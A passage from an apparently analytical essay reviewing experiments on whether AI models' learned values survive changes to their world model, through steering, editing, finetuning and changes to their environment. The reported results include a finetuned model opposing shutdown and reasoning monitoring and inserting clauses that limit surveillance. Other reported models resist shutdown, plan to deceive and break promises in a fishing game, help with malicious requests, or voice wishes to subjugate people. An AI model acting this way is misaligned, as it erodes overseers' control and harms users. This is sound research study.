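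Some answers reversed. On a scale from −1 for "no" to +1 for "yes", the average answer about life after death went from −0.73 to +0.53, close to the human average of +0.61. Lower confidence can't explain that reversal, but a general tendency to say yes might, since the examples used to derive the vector contrast affirming something with denying it. The question also concerns a belief rather than a value, so the change doesn't show that any value moved.

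Kim and colleagues also tested an intervention on what the models had learned about safety. It raised attributions of mind by roughly half as much as steering did, but it reduced the divergence on the values questions by 1.48, about as much as steering did. If the moral answers depended on the models' view of minds, this intervention should have changed them less than steering did. Five questions can't establish much, but this is further evidence that something else changed the answers. Kim and colleagues say that whether self-attributed consciousness causes the other changes remains to be tested.

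The study bears on the editing row of the table. Taken at face value, it would support the fragile-values prediction of a large effect when kinds merge. It would also count against the natural-abstraction prediction if having a mind is a natural category. It would fit the mechanism-based view only if the values depend on the model's concept of a mind, and it is hard to see why they would. The simpler explanation is that the model's manner of answering changed.

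### Finding a goal and changing it

The mechanism-based prediction for editing requires knowing which representations a value depends on. In an early success in 2023, Turner and others studied a small network that had learned through reward to find cheese in mazes, and redirected it by altering activations that tracked the cheese. More recent work uses language models, where the goals usually come from a prompt.

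In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B programming tasks with two to four steps, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting something. They looked for attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, whose output represented the next step independently of the programming language. To find them, they copied head outputs from a run on one task in C++ into a run on a different task in Python, then kept the heads that made the model start the C++ task in Python. From the output of the 122 heads they kept, they could get a correct description of the next step over 90% of the time three tokens before the model began writing it.

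They then made a larger set of 250 heads read the task description from another prompt. The model carried out the other prompt's step about 94% of the time. It apparently keeps rereading the goal in the prompt and comparing it with the code written so far, rather than storing the goal while it works.

This result fits the mechanism-based view's prediction in the editing row, since the model pursued whatever the heads read. But the experimenters replaced the goal and left the model's representation of programming unchanged. A learned value also has no sentence in the prompt for the model to reread, so the result may not apply to it. When the researchers cut the 122 heads off from the task description, the model still performed well, and its performance dropped sharply only when they cut off all 250. In a future test, a value could likewise survive an edit because the edit missed some of the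 routes by which the network uses a concept.

Finding a representation doesn't guarantee that changing it will affect behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through small grids toward a goal square. A probe could roughly recover the model's estimates of its own position and the goal's. Replacing activations at a single layer, at the positions the probe had read, didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations at every layer, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its move. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) similarly found that a readout predicted how settled an agent was on its next action, but steering produced the intended action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering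 in a random direction. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg distinguish between containing a world model and using it. Researchers could therefore edit a concept exactly where their probe finds it and still miss the representation that the value depends on.

Arghal and colleagues also compared the agent's mistakes with the map the probe had recovered from it. About 58% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for that map. Some would match by chance, since there are only four possible moves, but many apparent failures to pursue the goal probably came from mistaken beliefs. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants to avoid injury, learns that stretching helps and starts to stretch. This is much like the diamond agent's trip to Botswana.

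One of their results involves something closer to a learned value. When a grid contained a key but no door, the agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this fits the mechanism-based prediction for environment change, that an old influence persists as long as the old inputs still activate it.

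### A direction for preference

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to locating learned values. The researchers repeatedly had Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to do, drawn from a pool of 6,000. They used these choices to calculate a utility for each task, then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87.

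They also steered the model with the probe's direction. When they added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, the chance that the model chose the favoured task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which way they steered. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The consciousness-vector study lacked this control.

The model seems to use the same direction for quite different preferences. When Gilg and colleagues prompted it to play an evil character, the probe began to score harmful tasks above harmless ones, and steering along the direction still controlled the character's choices. The model may therefore have a fairly general representation of how good an option is, while other parts of the network determine which options count as good. If an ontology shift disrupted only those other parts, the agent might pursue the wrong thing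 as effectively as before, like the diamond agent that collects soot.

The experiment changed the preference directly and left the world model alone, so it didn't test the mechanism-based prediction in the editing row, but it does supply a tool for testing it. A researcher could record the probe's scores for many options, edit a concept and see which scores change. But the probe also separates true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma, so an edit that changed what the model took to be true might move a score without changing what the model valued. The researcher would need to confirm the result with the model's actual choices.

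The tool may not work on every model or after every change to a model. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe predicted preferences well, but steering did not shift choices by a comparable amount. A probe trained on that model's default character was also almost useless for predicting the preferences of a version finetuned to be sadistic, although probes did transfer between finetuned characters in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. This matters for the retraining row because, if a probe stops working after retraining, the value may have changed or the network may represent the same value differently. Training a new probe on the model's later choices would help distinguish these two explanations.

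## Experiments that retrain a model into a new picture of the world or itself

Finetuning implants beliefs more reliably than editing does, but its effects on behaviour are harder to interpret. If a retrained model chooses differently, it might be applying its old values to new beliefs. It might also have learned to play a character with different values, or the training might have weakened its preferences in general.

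### Training GPT-4.1 to say it is conscious

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 normally denies that it is conscious. For *Consciousness Cluster* (2026), researchers finetuned it on 600 short questions and answers in which it says it is conscious and has feelings but still identifies as an AI. They then measured 20 preferences on subjects the examples never mention, such as survival, moral status and the monitoring of its reasoning. Some tests were single questions. In others, an automated auditor played a user and worked with the model over several turns.

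The finetuned model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, which the original never did. It also expressed a desire for persistent memory, an objection to having its thoughts monitored, and the view that AIs deserve moral consideration instead of treatment as mere tools. The largest shifts were in self-preservation, autonomy and privacy of thought. Its actions changed too. When the simulated user invited it to contribute to a proposal for analysing AI reasoning traces, it sometimes added clauses that limited the surveillance, and did so openly.

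Much of the model's behavior stayed the same. It still helped with tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences, and the researchers never saw it sabotage one. It acted on the new preferences only when explicitly prompted to. The researchers found no clear change in its attitude to having a physical body or to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It did express more empathy toward people. In a test for broad misalignment, it sometimes talked about wanting unlimited autonomy, but only under one of ten prompt settings, and it said it wanted this so it could keep helping users.

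To check whether any odd claim about itself would have the same effect, the researchers trained another copy of GPT-4.1 to say that it was running on a toaster. Its behaviour did not differ significantly from the original's. They also trained a copy to say, in the same short format, that it was not conscious. Compared with these baselines, the model trained to say it was conscious showed a broad shift in preferences. A model that claimed to be a conscious human behaved somewhat differently from the one that claimed to be a conscious AI, so the new preferences probably don't come just from imitating people.

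The effect varied a lot with the model and the method. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted in the same directions but less. A commenter noted that in the longer conversations DeepSeek showed almost no change on several safety topics, including monitoring of its reasoning. Telling the original GPT-4.1 in a system prompt to act as if it were conscious had a much stronger effect than finetuning. Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1, which express uncertainty about whether they are conscious, had similar preferences without a special prompt or finetuning.

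### An old moral view or a new character?

Another commenter suspected that GPT-4.1 already held the relevant moral views before finetuning. The commenter asked the original model to rate how good or bad various kinds of treatment would be for a "conscious AI", and its ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with the finetuned model's preferences. The table compares some of these ratings with the study's results.

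| Treatment of a conscious AI | Original GPT-4.1's rating | Shift in the finetuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Changing its values and persona without its input | −5 | Among the strongest |
| Permanently deleting its weights | −4 | Among the strongest |
| Shutting it down to free up computing power | −4 | Among the strongest |
| Giving it more autonomy | +4 | Among the strongest |
| Monitoring its reasoning | −2 | Among the strongest |
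| Giving it a physical body | +2 | No clear change |
| Red-teaming it | 0 | No clear change |

On this reading, GPT-4.1 already had a view about how people should treat conscious beings, and finetuning led it to believe that it was conscious. That would be a new fact rather than an ontology shift, because its world model already contained the category of conscious beings and finetuning only added GPT-4.1 to it. The value would have survived, but the fragile-values camp also expects values to survive new facts.

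The commenter called this a low-effort experiment with one prompt and one answer. A correlation of 0.77 leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained, and the original model objected only mildly to monitoring, which doesn't account for one of the strongest shifts. The correlation would also appear if finetuning had taught the model to play a conscious AI from fiction, since the same fiction could have shaped the original model's ratings. Another participant in the discussion proposed roughly this, arguing that "conscious agent" is a bundle of associated ideas and that saying "I am conscious" activates them.

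The system prompt result shows that the original network could already produce these preferences, since a prompt doesn't change the weights. Finetuning therefore didn't need to create a new value. But the result doesn't show whether the network produces these preferences by reasoning from a moral view or by playing a part.

I would expect a complete change of character to affect more than the treatment of AIs. One of the researchers noted that pretraining text contains many hostile conscious AIs and wondered why the model hadn't become one. The commenter answered that the model was still mostly ChatGPT, with ChatGPT's preferences and a new belief about itself. The model's continued helpfulness fits this explanation better than it fits a complete change of character.

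The manipulation check is also weak because it relies on the model's claims to be conscious, and direct claims are a poor measure of how deeply a model believes something. The 20 preferences could be evidence that the model uses the claim in other reasoning, but then the same answers can't also serve as an independent test of its values.

### What a belief says and how gloomy it is

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, had a better test of whether behaviour follows the content of a new belief. They used the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's cognitive model, in which a person's core beliefs about themselves shape how they react, what they notice and whether they try. They used three pairs of opposite beliefs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable.

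For each belief, they finetuned ten open-weight models on about 343 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions came from the point of view of someone with that belief but hardly ever named it. Before and after training, the models took a questionnaire with six replies to each item, one for each belief. Five kinds of question were not covered in the training, such as what someone would remember or how they would explain an event. On these, the models picked the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time after training, compared with an average of 16.7% for any given belief before it.

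Both the tone and the content of the training sentences affected which replies a model chose. If only tone mattered, a model trained to think itself incapable would choose "worthless", "unlovable" and "incapable" replies equally often, and each would make up 33% of its gloomy choices. Instead, replies matching the trained belief made up 46% to 52% of the choices that shared its tone. Tone alone predicted about 30% of the variation in how a new model's answers would change, and adding the specific belief raised this to 40%.

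The contrast was clearer in behaviour. Models taught that they were incapable answered "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as their "capable" counterparts, on questions that both could answer correctly. Beliefs about being worthless or unlovable had much less effect on this, though the difference was smaller in Gemma-4-E4B. Similarly, the "worthless" models were less likely to state a need of their own, and the other negative beliefs reduced this less. But trust, confidence, accuracy in social reasoning and giving up on hard problems all depended on whether the belief was positive or negative, regardless of which belief it was.

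In Wu and colleagues' experiment, any negative belief about itself would have made a model stop trusting others. If they had trained only the incapable and capable models and measured only trust, they would have found a difference and might have attributed it specifically to the model's doubts about its competence. The same problem arises with the assistant that protects beings with souls. If researchers retrain it on bleak texts about a soulless universe and it becomes less protective, they need to compare it with an assistant retrained on equally bleak texts about something else to tell whether the missing souls or the bleakness changed its behaviour.

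Even the effects that depended on content need not reflect a change in values. A model that cares about accuracy and believes it is incapable should say "I don't know" more often. Refusal of harmful requests, the clearest learned value in the study, hardly changed, with rates between 94% and 100% in every condition. This fits the mechanism-based view, because refusing to help a criminal doesn't seem to depend on self-esteem.

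The beliefs were also less specific than they appear. Training on a model's own reactions changed its judgements about other people by about as much as its judgements about itself, so the model may have learned that people in general are incapable. When Wu and colleagues corrected for Llama-3.1-8B's preference for each reply regardless of the situation, the shift fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Much of the questionnaire result could therefore reflect a preference for certain sentences. Such a preference doesn't explain the extra "I don't know" answers to factual questions, which look nothing like the training data.

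### Learning that users are exploitative

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed what models believed about their users. They generated four matched sets of documents, including news articles, research papers and forum threads, covering 1,625 scenarios in which people use AI. The sets differed in the main motive they attributed to users: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own legitimate interests, or just getting the task done. They then finetuned separate copies of Qwen3-32B on each set.

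Their manipulation check was unusually thorough. Besides questioning the models about their beliefs, they used a truth probe trained on the original model with unrelated statements about cities and translations. By this measure, each finetuned model represented its own set's claims about users as truer than the rival claims.

Many of the changes in behaviour are what we would expect if the model had kept its values but lowered its opinion of people. In a trust game, the model has $10 and can send some of it to another player, who receives three times the amount and may return part of it. After reading a record of ten exchanges in which the other player had returned little, the model trained on exploitative users sent $0.08 when that player was a person and $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return. It was therefore suspicious of people rather than generally stingy.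 It also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while the other models did so for at most 2%.

Other results are hard to explain by suspicion alone. In one version of the game, the other player was an AI user with a generous record. The model trained on helpful users and the one trained on exploitative users both expected roughly $15 back if they sent the full $10. But the first sent about $8.60 and the second about $3.70. If only their beliefs about the other player had changed, similar expectations should have led to similar transfers.

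This model was more lenient with malicious requests, whereas a suspicious model with its old values should also be stricter about them. On a scale where higher scores mean more help, it scored 0.27 for malicious requests, compared with 0.03 for the original model, and it helped more when the user's earlier requests had been exploitative. It was slightly less helpful with harmless requests. The documents contain many examples of people using AI to exploit others, so the model may have learned that assistants help with exploitation, or picked up the users' attitudes.

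A fishing simulation suggests the same conclusion. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave doubles each month up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons, the stock recovers fully. Groups made up only of the original model sustained this for all 12 months. When Kumar and colleagues replaced one member with the model trained on exploitative users, all 15 groups ran out of fish before the end. The newcomer took 23.3 tons on average in the first month, and in every run it privately planned to mislead the others. Although its partners had taken 10 tons each, it still exceeded the limit it had promised to keep in 82% of the months that followed a promise. An expectation that everyone else would overfish might explain the large early catch, but it less easily explains these broken promises.

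Kumar and colleagues tested several other explanations. The fishery still collapsed after they removed the documents' descriptions of how AI assistants behave. Training on stories about misaligned AIs had a different effect: 5 of 15 groups survived, and the model planned very little deceit. Documents about misfortunes that were nobody's fault didn't make the model suspicious of users, so a negative tone alone doesn't explain the suspicion. Limiting how far the model could move along an internal direction associated with the usual assistant character barely changed its beliefs or the money it sent.

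The limit on character drift is less conclusive than it sounds because it covers only one direction, and a model could come to like exploiting people without moving much further along it. The finetuned model also scored highest of the four on the "dark triad", a set of traits that includes manipulativeness. I think the documents changed the model's beliefs about people and, to some extent, what it was willing to do to them. The trust game with the random device is good evidence that its beliefs changed, and its help with malicious requests is good evidence that its willingness to harm people did too.

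The researchers repeated the experiments on OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, and some details differed. The version trained on exploitative users sent a stranger $1.10, less than the $3.40 sent by the version trained on helpful users, even though it predicted that the stranger would send slightly more back. This is further evidence that changed expectations can't explain all of the change in behaviour.

### Answering as if it were the 19th century

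A model that places itself in the 1800s seems to have changed its world model much more than one that distrusts its users, because the world it describes should not contain antibiotics, computers or the model itself. Researchers had earlier found that finetuning on outdated bird names could make a model answer as if it lived in the 19th century. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search for training sets like this, each with about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers. They found 6,575 sets that produced one of eight target behaviours in a small Qwen model. Of the sets that produced the 19th-century behaviour, 85% had the same effect on all five other models they tried.

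They class this behaviour as a persona and detect it with questions such as what year it is. These questions can't show what happened to the model's values, because a model that was only mistaken about the date and a model playing a Victorian gentleman would both answer 1870 and get the same score. Asked about voting, the mistaken model might say that women can't vote but should be able to, while the one playing a gentleman might defend the restriction.

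The training sets often had several effects. Of 64 that Ye and colleagues showed to machine learning researchers, 67% also made the model resist shutdown. Ye and colleagues suspect that the original model usually answered questions about shutdown with disclaimers or standard refusals, and that finetuning simply made it more willing to engage. A change that looks like a new desire to survive could therefore come from dropping a stock reply. The same could be true of GPT-4.1's new opinions about shutdown, although the toaster and non-conscious versions partly control for this.

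Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, show how training a model on a single trait could lead it to adopt a whole character. They first trained models on documents about a fictitious character with two unrelated traits, such as a love of owls and a love of acacia trees. This alone didn't make the models express either preference. When they then finetuned the models to say that owls were their favourite animal, the models began to favour acacias too. Across three characters and two models, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. It never appeared without the documents, and in Qwen3.5-9B it appeared in at most 10% of answers when the finetuning was about a similar trait that the character didn't have.

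One experiment trained models on descriptions of a character who was interested in quantum mechanics and wanted to conquer humanity. When the models were then finetuned only to show an interest in quantum mechanics, they began to say that they wanted to subjugate people. Quantum mechanics gives no reason to want this. If a model lost its concern for people after retraining on physics, it would look like an ontological crisis, but the cause might be training data that described a physicist who didn't care about people.

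This sort of association is easier to rule out when the new belief and the new preference have no sensible connection. In the consciousness study they are connected, because many people think conscious beings deserve privacy and protection. A model could get from the belief to the preference by moral reasoning or by association, and the result would look much the same.

### When the training itself weakens preferences

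Even if training introduces no new character, it can make preferences less definite. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, measured this by having models choose between two items at a time from a set of 500. From the choices they estimated P, the probability that a model prefers one item to the other, and averaged |2P − 1| over the pairs. The result is 0 if the model is equally likely to pick either item in every pair, and 1 if it always makes the same choice within each pair.

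After Qwen3-14B was trained on synthetic documents meant to give it one of four behaviours, such as promoting animal welfare, its score fell on average from 0.653 to 0.334. This means its chance of choosing the favoured item in a pair fell from about 83% to 67%. It also became worse at telling what was real. Its estimate of the probability that Harry Potter was a real person rose from 1% to 55%.

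The score fell less when Nutter and colleagues trained on the same documents in another way, which weakens the support this result seems to give to the view that values are fragile. They trained the pretrained model on the documents, before it had learned to act as an assistant, and added the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant. The assistant believed in the documents' invented companies and people just as strongly, but its score fell only to 0.445. In Llama-3.3-70B, the score fell from 0.848 to 0.416 with ordinary finetuning and to 0.733 with the alternative.

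Much of the damage must have come from the training method, because the two methods would have been about equally harmful if the beliefs themselves had done most of it. The researchers found the same pattern when they implanted five false facts. The alternative method avoided 85% of the loss there but left the beliefs somewhat weaker. Anyone who compares a retrained model only with the original would mistake this damage for an effect of the new world model. Kumar and colleagues have less of this problem because they gave all four of their models the same kind of training.

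### Learning the world first, then the values

If values and world models develop together, the order in which a model learns them should matter. The experiments closest to testing this use midtraining, a stage between pretraining and finetuning in which a model is trained on many documents about a subject. *Model Spec Midtraining* first trained models on documents explaining how they should behave and why, then finetuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical finetuning could end up with different values, depending on the explanation in their midtraining documents.

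This shows that what a model has already learned can determine which value it learns from ambiguous examples. Anthropic also reports that training on the documents before finetuning reduced harmful behaviour by AI agents more than finetuning alone, for every amount of finetuning data tested, from 1,250 examples to 80,000. But the documents were about values as well as the world, and the model was trained on them before its values formed. Nobody appears to have run the more relevant comparison, in which one copy of a model learns a value before it learns a new world model and another copy learns the value afterwards.

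Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied how firmly such values hold. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about assistants that follow a fairness-based charter that never mentions cost, and others on documents about assistants that choose the cheapest crew. They then finetuned all the models on 8,192 assignments in which the two rules gave the same answer.

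When the rules later disagreed, the version of GLM-4.5-Air that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the finetuning, replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the cheapest crew won, contrary to the charter. This version followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still recalled the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

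The collapse is large but fairly easy to explain. "Choose the cheapest crew" fits all 8,192 of the new examples, whereas the charter fits 8,028, so the data favor switching to the price rule. More worryingly, the model went on endorsing the charter, and a researcher who only asked about its values would have concluded that they had survived. The model also became more sensitive to price, following the charter less often as the approved crew became more expensive. The charter seems to still influence its choices, but much less than before.

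The finetuning method also mattered. When Baines and colleagues finetuned a Gemma model with reinforcement learning instead of example answers, the charter documents had much less influence. A version that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheap crew.

### How values fare in later training

Most learned values have to survive a lot of training unrelated to changing a model's ontology. If they also fade in that ordinary training, fading after an ontology shift is weak evidence that the shift caused it.

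In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested this with compassion for animals. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained on 3,000 synthetic texts on the subject and scored 60.2% on English questions about the treatment of animals. After finetuning on general helpfulness data, it scored 35.7%. After finetuning on programming data, it scored 65.2%, not significantly different from its starting score.

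This fits the mechanism-based view fairly well, since programming examples should leave intact most of what a compassionate answer depends on. But helpfulness finetuning also lowered English scores on a broader test of moral reasoning, from 58.0% to 46.4%, so the model may have become worse at discussing moral questions in general without caring any less about animals. The programming model also did worse than the starting model when trained with reinforcement learning. It scored 30.3% on the full multilingual set of questions, compared with an average of about 44% implied by the starting model's separate scores on English and non-English questions.

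Values learned earlier in training may last longer. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-32B. Both had alignment finetuning, but one was first trained on documents explaining the desired behaviour. Both were then trained further on harmless, unrelated examples. The version trained on the documents lost much less of the behaviour, though this was a single run. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that models resist later training and tend to return to what they learned in pretraining.

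On the other hand, according to Baines and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear as models learned to reason, so teaching a value early doesn't protect it from all later training.

The co-adaptation view predicts that a value will last as long as something keeps reinforcing it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) tests something close to this in small networks that learned a rule of conduct from people and then trained in a setting that rewarded only finishing the task. One type of network almost never broke the rule at first. By the end of the later training, it broke the rule about 12% of the time if that training also replayed all of its earlier experience. Without replay, networks broke the rule at least 99.9% of the time.

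On every view, a lesson should last longer if training keeps repeating it. But the networks lost the rule almost completely even though no one had changed the networks' picture of the world, which is another reason to train a comparison model on unrelated material.

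## Experiments that change the agent's environment

Retraining can change an agent's values and its world model at the same time, which makes it hard to tell whether one change caused the other. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the weights fixed and changing the agent's environment or the text it reads. But they then have to show that the world model changed, because an agent can react to a new situation or follow a new instruction without any change to its world model.

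### When the coin moves

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained to play CoinRun, a platform game that gives reward only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved it to a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal.

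During training, getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward, so the agent could have learned either goal. Moving the coin reveals which one it learned, as long as researchers don't count coins it picks up by accident. In a later paper on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may only have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. More varied training helps. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins scattered over the last 20% of the level went on to collect them anywhere.

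Arghal and colleagues found a milder bias in a language model. In grids with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key, GPT-OSS-20B picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Rotating or reflecting other grids made no significant difference to how the model moved, so a preference for one side of the grid is unlikely to explain the bias.

Moving a coin is not an ontology shift, because the agent's old categories, such as coins, walls and the ends of levels, still describe the new levels. The agent also kept the same value, which was to reach the end of the level. A researcher who counted only the coins the agent collected would wrongly conclude that its value had changed, which is another reason to identify an agent's value before testing it.

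### Training on one goal and then another

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies how an agent's whole training history affects what it pursues in unfamiliar settings. Brown and Young trained small networks to walk through 8 × 8 mazes to an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for each step that didn't reach it.

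Brown and Young trained one agent on each of 12 goals (a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue) for 3 million steps. They then trained a copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals for another 3 million steps, which produced 96 two-stage agents. They later added agents whose training mazes also contained a worthless second object, bringing the total to 298.

The researchers tested each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs. Some of the objects had shapes that never appeared in training.

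To check whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the agent should choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((V_B − V_A)/400)).

If A leads B by 200 points, for example, the agent chooses A about 76% of the time. These scores can fit only if the choices are roughly consistent, so that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C usually prefers A to C. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. With near-ties excluded, the scores correctly predicted which option the agent preferred 89.73% of the time.

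Nothing in training required this consistency, so it is some evidence against the idea that values become inconsistent in unfamiliar conditions. However, the agents may have preferred whatever resembled their old goals, which would also produce a consistent ranking. Shape generally mattered more than colour in these preferences. For example, an agent trained on red crosses had a much stronger preference for crosses than for red things.

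#### How an old value limits a new one

Values learned in the first stage persisted through the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses.

When the two goals shared a feature, the old value also limited the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

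Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value v depends on how much the agent values each of its features. Training changes these feature values in proportion to

(1 − τv) σ(v) (1 − σ(v)),

where v is the goal's current value, σ is the logistic function and τ is a constant. Once v reaches 1/τ, the expression is zero and learning stops. The table works through a simplified version in which learning stops at a value of 1, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and all features start at 0 and learn equally fast.

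| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamonds only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red crosses only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When the agent trained on red diamonds starts training on red crosses, the value it learned for red already provides half the value it needs. Red and cross share the other half, so cross ends up with only 0.25. Diamond keeps its 0.50 because the second stage never involves diamonds. If the first goal had been a blue diamond, red and cross would both have started at zero and reached 0.50. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that comes on with the tone.

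The order of training had only a small effect overall. The full model predicted 87.71% of the agents' favourites correctly, compared with 87.10% for a version that ignored order and 77.28% for one that used only the most recent goal. Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used a single type of network, so other set-ups may behave differently.

#### What this means for co-adaptation

These small networks showed the path dependence that the co-adaptation view relies on. They also kept chasing blue diamonds after 3 million steps that never rewarded it. But keeping that value usually didn't hurt their performance, because most of the second-stage mazes contained no blue diamond. The networks in *Alignment by Socialization* lost their rule of conduct when later training rewarded only finishing the task, perhaps because following the rule interfered with finishing it.

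The inhibition result is harder to reconcile with the co-adaptation view. Suppose the diamond agent learns about isotopes while still getting reward for approaching diamonds. The co-adaptation view predicts that the value it places on diamonds will spread to the new representations. But if the old diamond concept still activates and is enough to make the agent approach, the agent has nothing left to learn from the reward, and the new representations gain little or no value. If the old concept then suddenly disappeared, the agent might stop caring about diamonds.

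If the old concept faded gradually, reward could make up for each small loss, and the new concept could take over. Brown and Young's model gives a specific reason to think the pace of change matters, as the co-adaptation view predicts. They didn't test this, because their agents' goals changed while the mazes, colours and shapes stayed the same.

### Changing an agent's instructions partway through

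Language-model agents often get their goals from a prompt, and goal drift is their tendency to depart from those goals over a long task. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied it by having models manage a fictional hedge fund whose goal was either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, in a simulation that forced a direct trade-off between the two.

In one test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then edited the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) to ask for low emissions and let the model continue for 10 more steps. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched.

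The researchers changed only the instruction, not how stocks or emissions worked, so the models had no reason to revise their world model. The researchers also replaced the old prompt without sending a message announcing the change. A model that carried on could therefore have missed the edit, or continued the pattern of its own earlier trades, without having a persistent value.

Such patterns can be strong enough to make a model drift from a goal it otherwise keeps. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 30 steps under pressure to care about the environment, and every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed on task. They then had the other models continue from the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash began to drift too, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to profit.

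Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini did not fully follow the profit goal under one prompt, but followed it consistently when the prompt made clear that the model's budget included stocks it already held.

An agent can also stop pursuing a goal because it has lost track of what is happening. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Most runs by capable models made a profit, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. An agent in that state may fail to restock the machine even if its goal hasn't changed.

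### Persuasion and role-play

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views, gave them something to debate or read, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs.

The questions were about moral dilemmas and whether to answer potentially unsafe requests, so these "beliefs" are mostly views about what is right, which are close to values. The debates therefore show that arguing directly about such views can change a model's stated values, but not that a new world model can.

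The same researchers also had models read political texts of up to 80,000 words, which could have taught them something about the world. After reading, GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated political views and Grok 4 changed 27.2%. GPT-5 changed 1.7% after doing its own research online.

If facts in the texts had caused these changes, hiding the relevant passages should have reduced them. Geng and colleagues masked between 10 and 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each political question. In a smaller set of tests with conservative texts, Grok 4's views shifted in 90% of cases with the full text and in 83% to 90% with sentences masked. They conclude that the broader framing of the texts mattered more than specific information. This makes it less likely that the models changed their political views by first changing their world models.

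Stated views also did not reliably predict behaviour. In the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% of its stated beliefs but 40.0% of its choices in tasks that required it to act on those beliefs. GPT-5's choices changed less than its stated beliefs.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a truth probe on Gemma 3 27B's internal representations, using general questions. They made sure the probe still worked when a prompt told the model to give the opposite of every real answer. Then they replayed a conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness. By the end, the probe scored the claim that the model has subjective experiences as more factual than the denial. Scores for answers to basic science questions stayed roughly the same.

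Lampinen and colleagues think role-play explains this better than a new belief about what kind of thing the model is. When they used a script in which two AIs argue about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speakers took turns. A lasting change in the world model shouldn't reverse whenever the speaker changes. A science-fiction story about a conscious language model had a much smaller effect. A truth probe is therefore a weak manipulation check when the intervention is a conversation, unless its reading stays the same after the model stops playing the role.

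### False facts in a prompt

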